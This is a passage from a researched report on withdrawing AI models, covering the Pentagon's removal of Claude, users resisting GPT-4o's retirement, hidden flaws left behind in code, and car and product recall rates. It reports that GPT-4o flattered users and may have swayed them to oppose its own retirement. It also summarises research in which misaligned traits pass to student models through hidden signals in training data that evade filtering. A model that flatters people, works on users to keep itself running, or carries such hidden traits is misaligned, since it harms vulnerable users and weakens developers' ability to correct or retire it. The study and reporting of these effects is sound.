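That month, Reuters found considerable reluctance to replace Claude. Staff and contractors considered it better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

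Others obeyed but lost time. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and called the change wasteful. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through that data.

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace the model. Any replacement also needed certification. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

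The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also claimed that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republished version of the BBC report, cites sources who said Claude had still been in use the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. The sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless they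 meant an earlier period. The BBC could not establish why the removal was late.

### Why the removal took seven months

The whole process took 220 days, much less than Saunders's estimate for certification alone. The department may have hurried its approvals, or ended some uses of Claude without replacing them. It also had other suppliers ready, since OpenAI had announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. None of the reports shows how much of the time went to certification, rebuilding software or delay.

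Staff had unusually little reason to replace Claude quickly. Nobody had told them that it was giving bad answers, and many thought it was the best tool they had. If it had been inventing intelligence reports, they would probably have wanted to drop it much sooner, even if that meant going back to spreadsheets. The war in Iran also made any interruption more harmful.

The legal position was also uncertain. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August, six months to the day after Hegseth set his deadline, a federal judge in California ruled for the company in a case about the wider government restrictions. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Ten days later, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The timing may mean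 that some people had waited for the court, but it could also be a coincidence.

Reuters and the BBC did not name the sources of several of the most vivid accounts. Contractors have an interest in describing the work as difficult, and Michael had an interest in describing it as a success. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but gave no measurements.

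Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how long an organisation would take to remove a dangerous model. The case is better evidence that an order alone doesn't remove a model quickly. Hegseth had authority over the department's staff and could exclude contractors who disobeyed, but the department still missed a six-month deadline. Anthropic said it couldn't switch the models off on the classified networks, so it couldn't have sped up the removal by shutting them down.

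### Keeping a replacement ready

Michael said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses several. O'Brien and colleagues had advised customers to keep a fallback for much the same reason, and Nagvekar describes how to set one up. The customer keeps a list of every product that uses a model, with the model's version and retirement date and a person responsible. Its software refers to the model by a name that the customer controls, so staff can redirect requests to another model without rewriting the product. The customer also keeps a second, tested model available in case the first fails.

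Keeping a fallback model ready costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Someone has to maintain two sets of prompts, repeat the tests when either model changes and, in a place like the Pentagon, certify both. The fallback also needs to be different enough from the main model that the two are unlikely to share a fault. An earlier version from the same developer is usually the easiest to adopt, but it may be too similar.

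A small pharmacy may reasonably decide that a second model isn't worth the expense and plan to have pharmacists answer questions instead. That plan works only while the pharmacy employs enough pharmacists. The Pentagon's staff could return to Excel because they still had the data and knew how to search it. An organisation that has cut the staff who once did the work, or never had any, would have to stop offering the service.

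## Users who resist a model's withdrawal

The Pentagon's staff were slow to give up Claude because it did their work well. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may also resist losing it, out of fondness. In August 2025, users who felt this way helped persuade OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days of removing it from ChatGPT.

### How people come to depend on a model

Much of this dependence is habit. Like the Pentagon's staff, people at home get used to one model's quirks, and come to expect a certain tone and sense of humour. The app may store earlier conversations, so users don't have to explain their job or family again. A replacement model may have the same stored history but respond to it in an unfamiliar way.

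Emotional attachment tends to grow with use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, an AI companion app. Their relationships with the chatbot generally developed through continued conversation, although some confided in it much more than others.

GPT-4o's training probably made users more likely to become attached to the model. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, reported that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates. The resulting model was good at making users feel emotionally connected to it, often by mirroring and encouraging them.

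Only a small proportion of ChatGPT users are strongly attached to it, but it has so many users that the total is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed over 4,000 users and studied 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more.

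### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no notice period. The older models disappeared from each account once it received GPT-5, and conversations started with them opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models, and GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right one for each question.

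The economist Albert Hirschman observed that when a service gets worse, customers can either leave or stay and complain. ChatGPT's users did both. Gizmodo reported a wave of cancelled subscriptions and online petitions, but gave no figures. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints quickly filled a Reddit question session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Public complaints can hurt a company more than private ones, especially during a launch, when journalists and potential customers are paying attention.

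Altman gave way within about a day. On 8 August he said that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, would get GPT-4o back while OpenAI watched how much they used it. By 12 August it was in the model menu by default for all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back. Altman also said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

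In September, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available for ordinary purposes while moving some of the riskiest conversations to other models. In October, Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users but said it would remain available to paying adults for the time being.

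On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. According to the company, newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against aspects of the decision, but this time the company went ahead.

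The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. It seems to count all ChatGPT users, including free users, who had no access to GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o again for each new chat. The Journal estimated that the people still using GPT-4o could number in the hundreds of thousands.

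OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. But officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. The Journal also reported that GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the April 2025 rollback, so the rollback had apparently fixed only the worst of the problem. Shortly after the retirement announcement, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their cases had pushed the company to act.

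### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers classified every post. About 27% described attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

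Lai also examined whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Among posts that mentioned this loss, 28% referred to users' rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of the others. The share rose to 52% among posts using words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief did not clearly follow this pattern. The result is suggestive, but people who complain of being forced into something may be likely to mention their rights whatever the cause.

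Wu's study covers the whole dispute, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. The table shows the main reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts giving a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
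| The manner or quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. A smaller share, 21%, opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including safety measures and the switching of sensitive conversations to a different model.

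Only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted that any replacement would be adequate, but people who had found one had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

Both samples consist of people who chose to protest in public, so they don't show how attached a typical user was. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each. Wu had also only begun to check the classifications. The check compared how five models and one person classified 200 posts, and it covered only the reasons people gave.

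Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026. It had been lower in August 2025, when OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw the model, so the number of posts probably did not decide the outcome. By February, most customers had moved to newer models, so OpenAI had fewer cancellations to fear. It was also facing lawsuits over harm GPT-4o had allegedly caused.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

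Replika's developer had faced a similar backlash in 2023, though it had not withdrawn a model. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, including adults. Companions that had previously produced erotic replies now responded with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

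*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day afterwards, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing terms related to poor mental health rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the removal to 63 (0.65%) afterwards. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. The shift towards negative posts was larger than in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal is the most likely cause.

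They also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether the option to return to the earlier version would reduce mourning after an update. Participants who imagined an update that made their companion cold scored 51 for mourning, or 39 if the company also offered the earlier version. In another experiment, with 302 users, even an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised the score from 14 to 21. A developer can therefore upset some attached users with a change it has good reason to consider an improvement.

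These results are weak evidence of how many users of a general-purpose assistant would feel the same. Replika's users chose an app that promised companionship, and in the two surveys 37% and 49% saw their Replika as a partner. De Freitas and colleagues recruited both survey samples from Replika communities and don't claim that the samples represent the public. The experiments measured how people expected to feel about an imagined change, and the Reddit data can't establish how many users became ill. The GPT-4o posts show that some people form similar attachments to a general assistant, but not what proportion of users do.

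### Whether resistance protects a fault or reveals a harm

Critics argue that OpenAI left a dangerous model in use for too long. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleged that the company knew of the danger from the beginning. The Human Line Project, which supports people affected by chatbot-related delusions, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases it had collected involved GPT-4o. These cases can't show how often the model caused delusions, especially since GPT-4o was the default for so long.

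In a more direct comparison, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave inadequate responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. If that is right, someone in an emergency who stayed with GPT-4o was at least a third more likely to get such a response, unless ChatGPT moved the conversation to another model. Attachment can also make it harder for a user to judge this risk. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model good at emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its retirement.

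Many users who opposed the withdrawal believed that GPT-4o had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, warned that removing it could lead some users to kill themselves. Their accounts suggest that an abrupt withdrawal can hurt people who depend on a model, even if their dependence is itself a problem. They don't show that GPT-4o was safer than its replacement.

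Both arguments can be right about the same model. The developer then has to weigh the harm of keeping it for another month against the harm of removing it before users are ready. Giving users notice makes sense when the fault does harm slowly and the developer can protect the people most at risk in the meantime, but much less sense when any further use could be catastrophic.

### Notice, support and preserved models

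OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in January 2026, neither of which was "plenty". It also published a help page acknowledging that losing a familiar model could be upsetting. It mainly offered users newer models with adjustable warmth. One of these was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI said it had improved in response to GPT-4o's users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

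Making it clear that a retirement is final may also help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* is not needed here.

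## What remains after a model is withdrawn

Even if every user accepts a model's withdrawal, the withdrawal only stops new output. Much of what the model has already produced is in other people's files, records and software, which work just as well without the model. For example, if a pharmacy has printed the model's advice in a leaflet, patients will go on reading it.

Four kinds of effect are likely to outlast a model:

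| What remains | Can anyone find it? | Can anyone reverse it? | Who has to do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and documents | Often only in part, unless someone recorded what the model wrote | Usually, by rewriting them, but old copies may survive | The organisation that uses them, and customers who must install the new version |
| Decisions | Yes, if the files show the model's output beside the decision | Sometimes, by reopening the case; otherwise only compensation is possible | The organisation that decided, or an appeals body |
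| Models trained on its output | Only if their developers recorded where the training data came from | Yes, by retraining without that data, at a cost | The developer of each such model |
| Agents' actions in other systems | Usually, while the logs survive | Some exactly, some partly, some not at all | The agent's user and the owner of the other system |

### Code with a hidden flaw

Suppose a company's programmers have used a hosted coding model for eight months when its developer discovers a fault. The model sometimes writes password-reset code that generates the secret links from ordinary random numbers, which an attacker can predict. The links look normal and pass the company's tests. The developer withdraws the model the same day, but the company's software keeps producing predictable links because it still contains the code the model wrote.

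The company's version history shows who saved each line and when, but not which lines the model wrote, because those are recorded under the name of the programmer who accepted them. The company can still narrow the search by date to the 300,000 lines its programmers changed in those eight months. All of those lines are suspect, even though the model may have written only 60,000.

Restoring the software to its state eight months ago would remove the flaw, but also everything else the company has built since then, so the company has to search for the flaw instead. A scanner that looks for known forms of the flaw finds 30 cases. Security staff, working separately, find 20 cases, including 15 that the scanner also found. The staff therefore found half of the scanner's cases. If they also found half of all cases, there are about 40 in total. The two searches found 35 between them, so about five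 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, since both searches are likely to miss unusual forms of the flaw.

Each case takes minutes to fix once someone finds it. But customers who run the software on their own machines have to install the update, and programmers may have copied the faulty code into other projects. The company must also check whether anyone has already used a predictable link to take over an account. The model's developer can't change the company's code, but it can describe the flaw exactly and, if it kept the model's answers, give them to the company to compare with its code.

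Documents that a model wrote may be harder to correct than its code. A scanner can search code for a known mistake, but bad medical advice can be worded in almost any way, and a pharmacy can't update a leaflet that a patient has taken home.

### Decisions that people made with a model

An organisation that wants to reopen its decisions needs to know which ones the model influenced. This is difficult when staff treated the model's output as one consideration among several. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that gave job applicants one to five stars. The tool had learned from a decade of mostly male hires, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters reportedly looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. A low score may therefore have kept one applicant from being hired and made no difference to another.

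The Dutch childcare benefits scandal left a much better record because parliament investigated it. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and the system counted dual nationality as a risk factor. According to Frimpong's summary of the inquiry, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances.

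These figures don't isolate the system's effect, since officials also decided how to treat the families it flagged. But switching the system off reversed none of the harm. Compensation from the state could not restore the time families had spent apart, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received any.

A model's outputs can also stay in an organisation's records after the model is withdrawn. If a false fraud warning remains in someone's file, an official may later treat it as fact, or a developer may use it to train the replacement system.

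### Models that learned from the withdrawn model

Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", a process called distillation, because it is a cheap way to make a capable model. They don't need the teacher's weights, unlike people who make derivatives by altering a downloaded model. A student trained on flattering answers will probably learn to flatter. Its developer could try to filter those answers out, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest filtering may not be enough.

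Cloud, Le and colleagues reported these experiments in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal or a tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and had it produce unrelated number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a student model on the rest and a control student on similar material from a model without the trait. They then asked both students neutral questions. Students trained on material from the teacher with the trait tended to acquire it.

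The original experiments found this only when the two models started from the same trained model or already behaved very similarly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind this condition. If two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved.

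Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and hardly any in Ministral. In one test with Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, compared with 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. In some tests with animals, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

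Researchers also disagree about the cause. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustments to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small model called Pythia, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

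Tang and colleagues also tested whether transfer requires a shared base. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, which are from different model families. Transfer therefore seems to be much stronger with a shared base but still possible without one.

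Among models trained on a withdrawn model's output, those most at risk of inheriting its faults are probably the developer's own later models and others built on the same base. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a biased teacher model from ordinary ones, and it did little better than guessing.

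Testing the student's behaviour can miss the trait too. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers generated by the one before. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference.

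These experiments mostly used harmless preferences and small models, so they don't show how often commercial models inherit serious faults this way. If a developer suspects that a student model has inherited a fault, the safest repair is to go back to a version from before it saw the data and retrain that version. Only the developer can do this, although a court may be able to order it to delete the student.

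### Undoing an agent's actions

Rolling back an agent, unlike rolling back a model, means undoing what it has already done, which may involve files, databases and other companies' services.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an AI agent's working context and workspace files at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents using two versions of GPT-5.4 completed more work with this system than when they carried on, restarted or had a second model check each action. But the system can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

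When an agent's actions can't be rolled back, it needs compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. The idea comes from a 1987 database design called the saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes how a later system, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Compensation may be incomplete, since a refund doesn't undo a rent payment the customer missed while waiting for the money.

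Some actions can't be undone at all. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to put that state back;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A message or published file fails the last condition once someone has read it, even if the agent can delete it. In draft ratings, Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 agent tools they examined in their least reversible class. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, rating 75 the same as in the draft and 67 as harder to undo.

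Their tests also show how an exact restoration can do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but also erased changes someone else had made since. A more careful method kept changes to paragraphs the agent hadn't edited and left overlapping changes for later. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created made everything look as it had before, but also destroyed a row added later. This problem could be much worse after a recall, because people may have spent months building on what the agent did.

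Agents can also repeat an action by mistake while trying to recover. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an outside service completes a request but its confirmation gets lost. For example, a payment service might charge a customer, and the agent might charge them again as if the first attempt had failed. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault occurred. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Giving each request a label that let the service recognise a repeat fully solved the problem on the three test tasks where the service supported it.

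Restoring a saved state carries a similar risk, because the restored agent may have no record of what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration in which this led to a double payment.

Broader systems for reversing agents' actions are still mostly proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests standard procedures modelled on how banks void fraudulent transactions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, includes rollback among the responses a company's control system could order, but tested only the part that makes the decisions. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, designed a procedure for agents that modify themselves but has not tested it on a real agent. Lonkar accepts that restoring an agent's settings can't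 reverse actions it has already taken in the outside world.

### A procedure for retiring a system

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what a withdrawn system leaves in an organisation. The term covers contaminated data, procedures that still assume the system's output, lost staff skills, lost public trust, unclear responsibility and harm that nobody has put right. Each has a test question for auditors, such as whether staff could still do the task competently without the system.

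Frimpong's procedure for retiring a system has 13 steps. The organisation first defines what should trigger a withdrawal, then preserves the system's outputs, decision logs and data. It records what the system was for and reviews past incidents. It then checks its data, procedures, staff skills and treatment of the people affected. The other steps include an appeals process, a named person responsible for the remaining risk, repairs, a public explanation and a record of the lessons.

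Frimpong offers little evidence that the framework works. He or she does not apply the procedure to a withdrawn system or estimate how common these effects are. The Dutch case shows that serious harm can continue after a system is withdrawn, but Frimpong acknowledges that the Amazon case does not, because no verified account shows whether the tool affected hiring after its withdrawal. The framework also concentrates on the organisation that used the system, so it offers little help with students trained elsewhere or actions in another company's software.

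Organisations also have a reason to avoid the procedure, because it produces evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong therefore expects it to spread only if regulators or large customers require it, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation. Even then, an organisation can preserve only the logs it already has. The company with the flawed password links, for example, would have no record of which lines the model wrote.

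### Records that make repair possible

The most useful records are therefore the ones an organisation makes while the model still seems to work. A coding tool could mark each accepted line with the model's version and the date, and keep the mark when someone moves the line. These marks would have cut the company's first search from 300,000 lines to 60,000. For decisions, staff need to store the model's output with the final decision and note whether they saw that output before deciding. Developers who train a model on another model's answers need to record which model produced each answer and keep a copy of their own model from before that training.

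Agents need more detailed records that show what existed before each action, the other system's receipt, and any deadline for cancelling. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves false, the agent's owner only needs to check the actions linked to it. Rollback was the least-covered stage in the 435 works the survey classified.

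A model's name alone may not identify the faulty version, because some developers change the model behind the name. The date and time of use help only if the developer publishes when it made each change.

Storing whole conversations would create its own risks, because prompts can contain medical details or trade secrets. The pharmacy can work out whom to call if it keeps only the model's version, the time, the drug discussed and a reference to the patient's file.

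## How well recalls work for cars, consumer goods, drugs and medical devices

A pharmacy with good records can call every patient who received bad advice, but some won't pick up and others won't act on what they hear. Makers of cars and household goods have had the same difficulty for decades, and regulators have counted the results. Their usual measure is the completion rate:

**completion rate = units remedied ÷ units affected**

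If a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars and dealers repair 65,000 of them, the rate is 65%. In the terms used earlier for models, this is roughly control multiplied by uptake. The rate doesn't measure efficacy, since a car counts as remedied whether or not the repair worked.

For products, the word "recall" also has a looser meaning that includes repair. A recalled car usually gets a new part at a dealer and returns to the road, and the equivalent for an AI model would be a patch.

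### Cars

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to owners within 60 days and offer a free repair. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a completion rate of 61% for vehicles that the major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022, measured at the fifth quarterly report on each recall. Annual rates ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. NHTSA excludes exported, stolen and scrapped vehicles from the denominator and relies on makers' counts that it can't verify.

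Newer cars have much higher completion rates. For recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old, the rate was 84%. Owners of these cars still take them to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows who bought them. For older cars, NHTSA's table gives 34% for vehicles aged four to nine and 63% for those aged ten or more, but the two rows seem to be swapped, because in 2021 and 2022 no model year in the oldest group had a rate as high as the group's average in the table.

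Completion rates also fall when the remedy is delayed, from about 80% when it is available within 60 days to about 50% when owners wait a year. Some owners who hear that the part isn't ready probably never call again.

### What gets people to respond

Carmakers have a large advantage over most manufacturers because each US state keeps a register of vehicle owners, but these registers go out of date. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year, and one carmaker found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters.

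Owners who do get a letter may not understand or believe it. In interviews described by NHTSA, many owners of cars with dangerous airbags thought the airbag might only fail to inflate, when it could explode and throw metal into the cabin. Words such as "kill" and "explode" prompted more repairs than "defective". Some owners mistook the letters for scams or sales material. When state motor vehicle departments wrote to owners under their own logo, repair rates were two to three times as high as when only manufacturers sent notices.

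Recall repairs on cars are free, but about 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting one done. In the same research, 41% said a free loan car would make them more likely to go, and carmakers that sent technicians to people's homes raised their completion rates significantly. Reminders also helped, especially when they came through several channels. NHTSA took many of these findings from pilot schemes in one unusual recall, and it acknowledges that there is a lack of peer-reviewed research on which methods cause people to act.

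NHTSA can't force owners to repair their cars. Australia came much closer to doing so during the same airbag recall by banning the registration of unrepaired vehicles, and it reached a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA warns that a similar rule in the United States would hurt poorer households most, because they more often own older cars and have no other way to get around.

### The Takata airbags

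That recall, the largest in US automotive history, covered airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata. It grew for years as regulators added vehicles, so the figures below have different denominators.

| Date | Under recall | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015 | 23.4 million airbags | 22.5% repaired |
| September 2017 | 31.5 million vehicles | 36% repaired |
| Late 2018 | 50 million inflators | 67% replaced |
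| 2026 | Over 40 million vehicles | More than 4.8 million still on the road unrepaired |

The first row comes from Cars.com's *Takata Recall Update*, and the second from Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported the 2018 count. The last count is from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, as reported in Car Dealership Guy News' *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*.

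At first there weren't enough replacement parts for the Takata airbag recall, so NHTSA scheduled repairs by risk, starting with older cars and those in hot, humid places. Many of the vehicles were old and had changed hands. Mercedes-Benz repaired 70% of the cars in its other recalls but only 12% of those with Takata airbags.

Progress on the Takata airbag recall sped up once carmakers changed how they contacted owners. The recall's independent monitor reported in NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* that many carmakers had raised their completion rates from 40% to 70% within a year. The carmakers used better data to find owners and concentrated on the most dangerous vehicles. NHTSA later reported that about 50 million inflators had been "repaired or otherwise accounted for", but that count includes some that nobody repaired.

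The defect in Takata's airbags has killed 28 people in the United States and injured another 400. Millions of cars were still unrepaired twelve years after the recall began, even though the fault was deadly, owners were listed in a register and the repair was free. CARFAX counted 6 million unrepaired cars two years before its latest figure, but some of those no longer counted have probably been scrapped rather than repaired.

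### Household goods

A company that sells toasters usually doesn't know who bought them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees US recalls of household products, analysed 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. According to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), companies corrected 65% of the products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had.

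The gap is large because the overall figure includes stock in factories, warehouses and shops. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters, of which 65,000 are unsold and 35,000 are in people's homes. If it collects all the unsold heaters and 6% of those in homes, it can report a completion rate of 67%, although almost 33,000 heaters are still in homes. An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by publishing one figure that combines hosted copies, which it can easily correct, with downloaded copies it can't reach.

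About half of consumers took part in recalls when companies could contact nearly all buyers directly, compared with about 6% when companies relied on a press release. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, which people press to call for help, did especially well. Their makers had contact details for the buyers, and a transmitter that might not work is an obvious danger to its owner. Consumer participation was also higher for products costing $10,000 or more, at 32%, than for those under $20, at 4%.

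Recalls of more dangerous products did not reliably get a better response. Products that CPSC staff judged higher-risk had lower correction rates than those in its fast-track programme. CPSC did not explain this, and the two groups may have differed in price or in how easily companies could contact buyers. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the company announced the recall.

The 6% probably understates how many people acted, because it leaves out owners who simply threw away a cheap product, such as a toaster, after reading about the recall. In a separate study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the people believed to be using the products had contacted the company. The 6% may also include people who never fixed their product, because when a company sends out a repair kit, CPSC counts the request without knowing whether the customer installed the kit. GAO, the US Congress's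 auditor, has criticised CPSC for relying on this one measure.

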